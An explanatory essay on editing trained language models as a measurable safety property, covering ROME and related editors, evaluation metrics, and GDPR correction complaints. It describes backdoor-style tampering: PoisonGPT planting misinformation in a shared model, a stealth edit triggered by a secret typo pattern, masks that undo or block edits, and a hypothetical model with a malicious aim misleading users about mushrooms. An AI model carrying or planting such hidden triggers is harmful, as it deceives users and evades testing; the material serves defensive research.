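# Editability After Training as a Measurable Safety Property of AI Models

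## What does it mean to edit a trained model, and why does safety depend on it?

Model editing means changing one chosen thing in a trained AI model, such as a fact it gets wrong, while leaving everything else as it was. The field developed around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and produce answers a word or part of a word at a time. Training one takes months and costs a great deal, and faults keep turning up afterward. The model may name an official who has since left office, make a false statement about a user, or give a tester instructions for something dangerous.

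An edit is a targeted change to a trained model's weights (the numbers set by training), or an added component, meant to alter one piece of knowledge or behaviour. An editor is the procedure that turns an edit request into a changed model. Editability is how reliably, narrowly and durably a given editor can change a given model, and with how few resources. It matters for safety because developers do not find every fault before release, so safety depends a good deal on what they can do about the faults they find later.

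### Weights, activations and layers

A language model consists of billions of weights or more and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and nudges each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. When training stops, the weights stay as they are. Fine-tuning, the oldest way to change a finished model, is more training of the same general kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can change any weight.

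When a user types a question, the model turns each word or part of a word into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with each input and disappear once the answer is complete, while the weights remain for the next user. Some repairs to a chatbot change only the activations and leave the weights as they are.

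Almost all large language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "Tower" can pick up the fact that "Eiffel" came before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call the feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

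$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that pushes many of the intermediate numbers to zero or close to it. Each of those intermediate numbers is a neuron. A row of $W_{\text{in}}$ fixes which pattern makes the neuron active, and a column of $W_{\text{out}}$ fixes what the neuron contributes when it is.

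Each of a layer's two parts adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. The running total, called the residual stream, passes to the next layer. The word the model produces after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" therefore depends on a sum that includes every layer's contribution.

### Why a fact has no single address

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys a line of research that treats the MLP block as a key-value memory. The incoming pattern is the key, and the vector that the block adds to the residual stream is the value. The essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* gives the usual example, in which a representation of the Eiffel Tower goes in and the resulting vector makes "Paris" a much more likely next word. If this description were complete, correcting a fact would be like changing one entry in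 a database.

The database picture is partly right. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts as lying in the weights in a "distributed but partially localizable form", and cites experiments from 2022 in which the recall of a fact depended disproportionately, but not exclusively, on a few MLP blocks in the middle layers. The paper also reports a finding by Hase and colleagues that is harder to square with the database picture, because an edit's success does not seem to correlate with whether the editor changed the place where the fact was stored.

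Even within a single matrix, facts share space. Suppose that a matrix $W$ turns the key $k$ into the value $v$, and that a developer wants it to give $v^*$ instead. The simplest correction is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - v)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

which gives exactly $v^*$ for $k$. For any other key $k'$, however, the output moves by $(v^* - v)$ times $(k^{\top}k')/(k^{\top}k)$. If that overlap between the keys is a tenth, a tenth of the correction lands on a fact that nobody asked to change. The shift is zero only when the two keys are at right angles, and a space of 10,000 dimensions has room for just 10,000 directions that are all at right angles to one another. A model has to deal with far more people, places and turns of phrase than that, so its keys overlap. Real editors use more careful formulas. Still, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* notes that the update in ROME, an influential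 editor from 2022, is exact for the edited fact but carries no explicit safeguard for the others in the same matrix.

Some overlap is desirable, because an edit that changed the answer to one exact sentence but to no paraphrase of it would be useless. Correcting a person's birthplace should change the answer to every rewording of the question, but not the answer about the person's employer. *ALOE* (2026) calls choosing what to store the "write problem" and choosing which internal states should receive it the "address problem". If the address is too narrow, the edit works only for the wording used to make it, and if it is too broad, the new answer appears in response to other questions. Researchers score these outcomes as reliability, generality and locality, which the next section defines.

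### Facts, dangerous knowledge and behaviour

Correcting a wrong fact is the easiest edit to specify, because the developer can write down both the old answer and the new one. Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, has no correct replacement. The developer wants it removed so that even a determined user can't retrieve it, and further training for this purpose is called unlearning. A harmful behaviour, such as a habit of flattering users or cheating on tests, is harder still to specify, because no single sentence in the model's output amounts to the habit, and it may appear in situations that no one thought to try.

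*How model editing could help with the alignment problem* describes a thought experiment in which developers want a chatbot to stop telling people where poisonous mushrooms grow, so they overwrite every association between a poisonous species and its habitat with a random one. Even if this edit succeeds, a user can paste a field guide into the conversation, which puts the information back in the model's activations. And if the model had somehow acquired the aim of getting people poisoned, it could pursue that aim without the deleted facts, by praising the health benefits of wild fungi and downplaying the need for caution. The thought experiment assumes a malicious aim instead of demonstrating one, but its narrower point, that removing the facts a behaviour draws on does not remove the behaviour, seems sound.

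### Other ways to correct a deployed model

Editing competes with simpler remedies, most of which developers already use. The table sets out what each one leaves in the weights.

| Remedy | What the developer does | What the weights hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model on corrected data | New values throughout; the fault can return if its cause lay outside the corrected data |
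| Rollback | Puts an earlier saved version back into service | Whatever the earlier version held, including its own faults and without later improvements |
| System prompt | Places standing instructions ahead of every conversation | The fault, unchanged |
| Retrieval | Adds search results or documents to the user's question | The fault, unchanged, though the documents may outweigh it |
| Output filter | Runs a separate program that blocks or replaces answers | The fault, unchanged |
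| Edit | Changes selected weights or adds a component | Ideally the correction and no other difference |

Retraining is the most thorough of these and by far the most expensive, so it is a poor way to address a complaint about one sentence. Rollback is quick, but it helps only when a recent update introduced the fault. System prompts, retrieval and filters are cheap and easy to reverse, but they depend on the developer running the service, because anyone who runs the weights on another machine can leave them out.

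ChatGPT's handling of certain names is a public example of a filter. In late 2024 users noticed that the chatbot broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names with the same effect and reported that the practice probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

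The names caused no trouble for programmers who used OpenAI's models through its developer interface, which indicates that the block was outside the model. The block also applied regardless of context, so a teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have got help sorting the class list. One engineer showed that the name in faint type inside an image was enough to stop someone else's session. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" and said a tool had flagged the name by mistake.

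### The noyb complaints

In April 2024, noyb, a Vienna non-profit that brings data-protection cases, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the figure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to rectification, so the complaint made it a legal question whether a company must be able to correct a single fact.

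According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block prompts containing Schrems's name, but that would also block everything else about him. This is the complainant's account, though it fits what users later saw of the name filter.

A second complaint followed in March 2025, this time in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It invented a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The story included his real home town and the correct number of children. In the complaint, noyb (2025) asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and edit its model, specifically to "fine-tune" it so that it gave accurate results about him.

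By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped producing the false story about Holmen because it now searched the web when users asked about a person. OpenAI made the same point in a statement quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. But search is a form of retrieval and does not change the model's weights. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the false data may still be inside the system, and that Holmen cannot be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

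The remedy requested in the objection may be the wrong one. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis with Per Meyerdierks, points out that a hallucination is newly generated content, not a copy of an error in the training data. If so, the weights may never have held a sentence about Holmen to delete, and a retrained model with equally little information about him could invent something else. The model needs to stop making up life stories for strangers. Schrems's birthday is different because it has a correct answer, which an editor could in principle write into the model. Researchers had published editors for this purpose by 2022, but they worked mostly on small models, and *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* listed the near absence of edits to models like GPT-4 as a limitation of the field.

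Neither complaint has produced a decision. noyb's log of the first case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records an attempt at conciliation in Austria, a finding in September 2024 that the matter was not for Austria alone, and a move by January 2025 to a complaint-handling unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's list of open cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the case as pending in about October 2026. The Irish commission had also become the lead authority for the Norwegian complaint by June 2025, and noyb still listed that complaint as pending in late 2026.

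Regulators elsewhere have not filled the gap. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes that decision as the only final European enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period. It lists violations concerning matters such as the legal basis for training and age checks, but does not mention correcting a false statement. Jansen raises the more basic question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data.

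OpenAI now accepts requests for correction or removal. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026, version of August 24), the company considers them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". On that wording, what a person can obtain depends partly on how editable the model is.

### Repair and tampering

Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit it, whatever their purpose. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that editing methods attract malicious actors because they are widely available, effective and hard to notice, and need little computing power. A developer fixing a fault would want most of the same qualities. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers edited a piece of misinformation into a model and put it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, where it went undetected until they told the site's staff.

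Outsiders cannot edit a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters and system prompts. Only repairs made in the weights themselves are sure to be included in the download, and the person who downloads the model can try to edit those too. The same editability that makes a model easy for its developer to repair may therefore make it easy for others to alter.

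## How can editability be measured?

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk et al., 2020) defined editing as an operation whose results a developer can score. Most of its experiments used image classifiers, which are easy to score because each answer is a single label.

They write $\theta$ for the model's weights and treat the editor as a function

$$\hat\theta = \mathrm{Edit}(\theta, l_e)$$

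which takes the old weights and a constraint $l_e$ and returns new weights. The constraint is a number that falls to zero once the edit has worked. If the model should give image $x$ the label $y_{\text{ref}}$, then

$$l_e(\hat\theta) = \max_i \log p(y_i \mid x, \hat\theta) - \log p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, \hat\theta)$$

The first term is for the label the model now ranks highest, so the difference is positive while another label ranks above $y_{\text{ref}}$ and reaches zero when $y_{\text{ref}}$ ranks highest.

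A usable editor must be reliable, local and efficient. It is reliable if it satisfies the constraint for every request of the chosen kind, local if it disturbs the model's other predictions as little as possible, and efficient if it needs little time and memory. The simplest editor runs gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary training, on $l_e$ until $l_e$ reaches zero or a fixed number of steps has passed.

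### Training a model to accept edits

Editable Training, the method that Sinitsin and colleagues propose, prepares a model for its editor in advance. At each training step the algorithm makes a trial edit, checks how well it went, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar edit would go better next time. It minimises

$$\mathrm{Obj}(\theta, l_e) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,\max\bigl(0,\, l_e(\hat\theta)\bigr) + c_{\text{loc}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x,\theta)\,\|\,p(y \mid x,\hat\theta)\bigr)$$

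where $\hat\theta$ now stands for the weights after at most $k$ steps of the editor. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model good at its job. The second is positive only when the trial edit has failed within the $k$ steps, so it rewards reliability and speed together. The third averages, over ordinary inputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's predictions before and after the edit. It penalises side effects. The constants $c_{\text{edit}}$ and $c_{\text{loc}}$ set how much the two editing terms count against the main task.

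The basic test used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a standard image network called ResNet-18. The experimenters made 1,000 separate edits, each assigning a random and usually wrong label to one test picture. They then measured drawdown, the mean change in error rate on the whole test set caused by one edit.

| Training | Editor | Test error before editing | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
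| Ordinary | Plain gradient descent, all layers | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary | RMSProp, third group of layers | 6.3% | 1.77% |
| Editable, $c_{\text{loc}} = 0.01$ | RMSProp, third group of layers | 6.31% | 0.86% |
| Editable, $c_{\text{loc}} = 0.1$ | RMSProp, third group of layers | 7.19% | 0.65% |

RMSProp is a form of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each weight. With the same editor, Editable Training halved the drawdown with almost no loss of accuracy, though training took about 2.5 times as long. Putting more emphasis on locality brought a smaller gain and raised test error by nearly a percentage point. In the first two rows, changing only the editor more than halved the drawdown of a model with no special preparation. Adam, another common optimiser, gave a drawdown of 19.4%.

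Results were more mixed when the team started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For ResNet-18, extra training for editability barely helped when the editor changed an existing group of layers, lowering drawdown from 3.89% to 3.78%. When the team added a new layer for the editor to use, drawdown fell to 0.57%, compared with 2.80% for a control with the same extra layer and further training but no editing terms.

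Drawdown has two weaknesses as a measure of locality. First, it averages over the test set, which can hide damage concentrated in one class. Sinitsin and colleagues found that in the unprepared CIFAR-10 model, most of the damage fell on pictures from the edited picture's original class. If all of a 1.77-point rise in error fell on one of ten equally large classes, the error in that class would rise by 17.7 points. Second, drawdown compares totals, so an edit that spoils a hundred correct answers and fixes a hundred wrong ones has a drawdown of zero.

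### Editability inside the model or supplied from outside

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended the problem to language models and added generality to the requirements. After an edit that makes Boris Johnson the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the model should also give his name when asked "Who is the UK PM?" Their editor, MEND, consists of small separate networks that turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a narrower one.

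The paper calls the editability that Editable Training produces intrinsic, because the model's own weights carry it. MEND provides extrinsic editability through parameters that are separate from the model. Intrinsic editability needs no additional parameters at the time of an edit, but to instil it, the trainer has to update the whole model while holding a second copy in memory for comparison, and has to repeat this for every new model. The training can also change the model's answers before any edit is requested. An extrinsic editor leaves the model unchanged until an edit is needed and could in theory serve several models. MEND took less than a day to train on one GPU, even for models with more than ten billion weights.

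On a small question-answering model with 139 million weights, the two approaches performed almost equally well on single edits, with success rates of 0.99 for Editable Training and 0.98 for MEND. With 25 edits at once, the success rate fell to 0.35 for Editable Training and 0.89 for MEND. Mitchell and colleagues could not run Editable Training on models with 2.7 billion weights or more because they ran out of memory. In a safety assessment, the distinction between the approaches affects what a score measures. Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets its intrinsic editability, while extrinsic editability depends on an editor that the developer may keep private, although a capable outsider could train another.

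### A geometric measure

Both papers measure editability by making edits and counting the results. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, instead looked for a number that could be estimated from a model's activations before any edits. Their theory concerns edits that change the response to a single prompt and are meant to leave every other response unchanged.

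To make such an edit, the editor runs the prompt through the model and records the vector that reaches a chosen MLP block at the last word, rescaled to length one. Call this direction $\tau$. It then finds the neuron in that block with the smallest incoming weights and overwrites it with a detector for $\tau$. Finally, gradient descent finds an output for this neuron that makes the model produce the corrected answer. If $\varphi(p)$ is the rescaled vector for another prompt $p$, the detector responds only when

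$$\langle \varphi(p), \tau \rangle \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With the threshold used in the experiments, $\epsilon = 0.005$, $\varphi(p)$ therefore has to lie within about 5.7 degrees of $\tau$. For all other prompts, the detector's output is close to zero, and the only change to the model is the loss of the neuron that the detector replaced. A second version puts the edits in an added block, called a jet-pack, with one row and one column of weights for each edit. A developer can withdraw an edit by deleting its row and column.

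The remaining danger is that unrelated prompts also set off the detector. How often they do depends on how the model's vectors are spread out, which the paper captures with a definition of intrinsic dimension. For vectors $x$ and $y$ drawn independently from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a threshold $\delta$,

$$n(\mathcal{D}, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\bigl(\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\bigr)$$

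The rarer it is for two random vectors to lie close together in this sense, the higher the dimension. The constants are chosen so that points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball have $n(\mathcal{D}, 0) = d$. Theorem 2 then says that the chance of a random prompt setting off the edit falls exponentially as the intrinsic dimension rises:

$$P(\text{a random prompt activates the edit}) \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + n(\mathcal{D}_\varphi,\; 2\epsilon(\epsilon - 2))\right)}$$

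where $\mathcal{D}_\varphi$ is the distribution of $\varphi(p)$ over random prompts. Two more dimensions halve the bound, and ten more divide it by 32.

The proof compares pairs of prompts. If two prompts both set off the detector, each lies within 5.7 degrees of $\tau$, so they lie within about 11.5 degrees of each other. The chance that two independent prompts both set it off is the square of the chance that one does, and it can't exceed the chance that two random prompts are within 11.5 degrees of each other. If one random pair in 10,000 is that close, at most one prompt in 100 can activate the edit.

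High-dimensional vectors make narrow edits possible because only a small share of directions lies close to any given one. On a circle, the directions within 5.7 degrees of a chosen one make up 3.2% of the total. On an ordinary sphere they make up 0.25%, and the share keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. A model's vectors have thousands of coordinates, but they cluster, so their intrinsic dimension is much lower. In layer 18 of GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, the intrinsic dimension was 16.7 for the jet-pack.

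### How well the geometry predicted results

Sutton and colleagues tested two transformers, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, and Mamba, which has a different architecture called a state space model. In the largest test, they gave each model 10,000 edits at once and ran the other prompts from the same dataset to count how many triggered an edit by mistake.

| Model | Worst case according to Theorem 2 | Observed |
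|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.48% | 0.06% |

The bound held every time but ranked the models in the wrong order, with Llama having the best guarantee and the worst observed rate. A worst-case bound doesn't have to rank models correctly, and three models are too few to settle whether this one does. The bound was more useful for comparing layers within a model. Intrinsic dimension peaked about halfway through the layers, where edits worked best, and was low in Mamba's early layers, where edits often triggered one another's detectors.

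The bound on the error rate also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the bound to about 10% or more in most layers. The paper also compares the jet-pack with GRACE, an earlier editor that stores corrections in a lookup table and applies them to nearby inputs. GRACE uses vectors that are less well spread, with a dimension of 13.9 in the same layer of GPT-J. According to the formula, this raises the bound from 0.22% to 0.57%, but the two editors had similar error rates in practice.

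A larger limitation is that the theorem is about locality, and Sutton and colleagues deliberately did not measure generality. A model could therefore score very well on this metric and still be hard to correct on a fact like Max Schrems's date of birth, which it has to get right however the question is worded.

### Does editability belong to the model?

The results so far suggest that a model's editability depends on the editing method, so it has no single value, although *Stealth edits* describes intrinsic dimension as a measure of it. The clearest evidence comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who tested two learned editors on the same 11-billion-weight model, T5-XXL. MEND had a success rate of 0.89, while the earlier KnowledgeEditor had 0.04. A test with KnowledgeEditor alone would have made the model seem practically uneditable.

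Editability also depends on which edit is requested. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model of about one billion weights through six saved stages of its training and counted how often its answer to each question flipped between right and wrong. The more often an answer had flipped, the easier it was to override at the end. *LMEnt* overrode answers by putting the new fact in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights, so the finding may not carry over to edits that do. Still, it makes it plausible that some facts in a model are much easier to edit than others.

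People who get hold of the model later can also edit it. *Stealth edits* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that someone has secretly edited to promise a free car, but only when the request contains a particular set of random typing errors. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this edit. The attacker benefits from the narrowness that the theorem guarantees and doesn't need the edit to generalize, so Sutton and colleagues conclude that higher editability in their sense also means higher vulnerability. Outsiders can also undo edits or prevent them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a mask, which suppresses selected parts of a model, on a small set of facts edited with ROME and a related editor, MEMIT. The mask restored the original answer for over 80% of those edits and for 70% of edits it had not been trained on. It could also block new edits.

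An editability score is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the model, the editor, the kind of request and what happens to the model afterwards, including what an attacker is allowed to do. Scores can still be compared across models if the other three stay fixed. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* follows this design by testing one editor, AlphaEdit, on five more models from four families.

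### The scoring method can change the winner

Even with all of that fixed, researchers can get different results from the same edited model. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four methods: MEMIT; LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights; an in-context method that puts all the new facts in the prompt; and a retriever that adds only the four most relevant facts to the prompt. The last two do not change the model, but researchers commonly compare them with editing methods. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones, after 16 simultaneous edits.

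| Scoring method | Retriever | In-context | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer is more probable than the old one | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.614 |
| Each word of the expected answer ranks first | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.095 |
| Expected answer appears in generated text | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.200 |

MEMIT is the best of the four in the first row, which shows the usual way to score CounterFact. It is the worst in the second row and third in the last. The unedited model gets 0.614 in the first row, presumably because many of the questions check that other facts have stayed the same. On RippleEdits, a benchmark that includes questions about an edit's consequences, the unedited model came first when the researchers scored generated text.

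The first method is lenient because a model can rate the new answer as more likely than the old one and still generate something else. Searching generated text is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it can count wrong answers as correct. One edited model, asked to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", wrote about the Italian Parliament and then said that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The expected answer was "Rome", so the program marked the response correct. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that such false matches were more common when the text was longer than about 30 tokens (words or parts of words). A second language model acting as judge did slightly better than text matching.

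The number of edits also affected the comparison. The in-context method's performance fell sharply on two of the four benchmarks beyond 64 edits, when the new facts no longer fit in the prompt, while MEMIT's fell less as the batch grew. LoRA, which the researchers had tuned for batches of 16, did badly at most other sizes.

Teacher forcing, another common practice, inflates the scores of editing methods more directly. The tester gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before asking for each next word, so an early mistake cannot affect the rest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method scored lower once the model had to generate its own answer, and that the weakest methods lost the most. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the model may write up to 50 tokens and must include the new answer and omit the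 old one. This catches models that begin with the new answer and then revert to the old one. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that all of these tests examine only text and cannot show belief depth, meaning whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

Locality scores can be just as misleading. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, while varying how strongly the editor was restrained from changing other behavior. After a weakly restrained edit, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in only 5.6% of cases, yet one accuracy score on unrelated questions barely moved, from 38.6% to 39.1%. The accuracy score didn't reflect this disruption because the unedited model was often wrong to begin with.

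The choice of unrelated questions also matters. After Mitchell and colleagues edited a version of T5 to output Opel as the maker of the Astra, it still gave Ford as the maker of the Mustang, but it now gave Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. Questions picked at random would usually miss this kind of error because they would rarely include another car.

### A profile of separate measures

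Each of these tests can miss what another finds, so editability is better reported as a set of scores than as a single number. Six measures cover the main ways an edit can fail.

| Measure | What it asks | A sound way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the model give the requested answer? | Let the model write freely, and require the new answer without the old one |
| Generality | Does the edit hold when the question is reworded? | Use rewordings that played no part in making the edit |
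| Locality | Do unrelated answers stay the same? | Compare with the unedited model's own predictions, and include closely related facts |
| Propagation | Do the facts that the edit implies change too? | Ask questions whose answers follow from the new fact |
| Durability | Does the edit survive further training, later edits and attempts to undo it? | Repeat the other tests after each of these |
| Cost | How much time, memory and data does it take? | Separate the cost of preparing the model or editor from the cost of each edit |

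Early tests did not measure propagation, the ripple effects of an edit on related facts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell from their data whether a model edited to reflect Boris Johnson's appointment as prime minister would still call him a private citizen. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) measures durability by comparing an edit's scores before and after fine-tuning, so the result depends less on whether the absolute scores are trustworthy. For removed knowledge, durability also includes how much further training it takes to bring the knowledge back.

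Averaging the profile into a single score would discard most of its useful information. Suppose one editor scores 80 out of 100 on each of the first five measures, while another scores 100 on four of them and zero on durability. Both average 80. If the task was to remove instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, the second editor produces a model that passes every test on the day of release but gives the instructions again after a little more training.

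Published results contain a real case. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports these scores for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on CounterFact:

| | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.00 | 3.42 | 100.00 | 34.47 |
| GRACE | 99.57 | 3.77 | 98.59 | 67.31 |
| ROME | 99.35 | 46.71 | 95.91 | 80.66 |

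GRACE averaged 67, a moderate score, even though its corrections hardly ever survived a change of wording. On that measure it scored almost the same as no edit at all. The first row also shows that an unedited model gets about a third of the available marks, because locality is always perfect when nothing changes.

Composite scores are still used. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), which looks for the best layer to edit, rescales each measure to the range observed for that model and dataset, then averages them all into an "Overall" score. This is reasonable for choosing between layers of one model, but it would be a poor way to compare two models, because each would be scored on its own scale. Setting a minimum for each measure avoids this problem and prevents high scores on some measures from hiding a low score on another. If a developer required generality of at least 40%, for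 instance, these figures show that ROME would pass and GRACE would fail, however high its other scores were.

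## How do editing methods change a fact inside a model?

ROME and GRACE score so differently on generality partly because ROME rewrites one of the model's weight matrices, whereas GRACE leaves the weights alone and stores its corrections in a separate table. Most editors that change the weights follow ROME's approach, known as locate-then-edit, which finds the layer where the model recalls a fact and then rewrites a matrix in that layer.

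### Finding the layer with causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing to find which activations a factual answer depends on. In the paper's example, GPT-2 XL should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every activation.
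2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise obscures the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they add noise again but put one clean activation back, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

The score for that activation is its indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

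Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLP contributions alone at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention contributions alone.

They also froze the MLP blocks at their corrupted outputs and repeated the test. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then did almost nothing, so those activations must affect the answer through the MLP blocks above them. Freezing attention had no comparable effect.

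Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that MLP blocks in the middle layers add what the model has learned about the building to the residual stream as the model processes the last token of "Space Needle". In their account, attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well.

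### The ROME update

ROME treats the output matrix of one MLP block, $W_{\text{out}}$ (written $W$ below), as a store in which each key $k$ retrieves a value $v = Wk$. The key is the block's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value is what the block adds to the residual stream. An edit takes three steps.

1. **Choose the key.** The editor places the subject's name after about 50 short random texts, records the neuron activity each time, and averages it into $k_*$. Averaging makes the key depend less on whatever comes before the name.
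2. **Choose the value.** Gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the building doesn't turn into something else. No weights change in this step.
3. **Rewrite the matrix.** The editor inserts the pair with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

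The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and it shows which directions are common among keys. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the update is the simple correction from the opening section. Otherwise, $C^{-1}$ makes the update less sensitive to common directions. The update is rank-one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The row determines how strongly a given key triggers the change, and the column determines what the change adds to the output.

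In one test, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, a claim the researchers had not supplied. It gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, both before and after the edit.

Since the key represents the subject, the edit works in one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer when a question names Seattle and asks for the city's landmark, so updating that answer requires a separate edit.

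### A two-dimensional example

Real keys have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how an edit affects other facts. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key retrieves itself and no direction is more common than another. The key $(1,0)$ should now retrieve $(0,1)$. The formula gives $\Lambda = (-1,1)$ and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

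The edited key now retrieves $(0,1)$, as requested. But suppose another fact has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, about 37 degrees from the edited one. Before the edit, this key retrieved $(0.8, 0.6)$, and now it retrieves $(0, 1.4)$. The two keys overlap by 0.8, so the second fact receives 80% of the correction. A key at right angles to the edited one, such as $(0,1)$, is unaffected.

This is why unwanted changes tend to appear in neighbouring facts.

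In a real model, the covariance matrix $C$ gives other facts some protection. If the sample of keys used to compute $C$ contained nine extra copies of $(0.8, 0.6)$, the share of the correction applied to that key would fall from 80% to about 19%. ROME therefore protects facts roughly in proportion to how often similar keys appear in Wikipedia, but it doesn't guarantee protection for any particular fact.

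### Holding other facts fixed

Now require the second output to stay exactly at $(0.8, 0.6)$. The update has to ignore that key completely, so its row must point along the only direction at right angles to it, $(0.6, -0.8)$. The edited key has a component of just 0.6 in that direction. To deliver the whole correction through this smaller component, the update must be $1/0.6 = 5/3$ times as large:

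$$\Delta = \frac{5}{3}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&4/3\\1&-4/3\end{pmatrix}$$

Both requirements now hold, but the new update damages retrieval for the key $(0,1)$, which the ROME update left alone. That key now retrieves $(4/3, -1/3)$. The damage gets worse as the two keys get closer. For keys separated by an angle $\theta$, the update grows by a factor of $1/\sin\theta$, which is more than 11 at five degrees.

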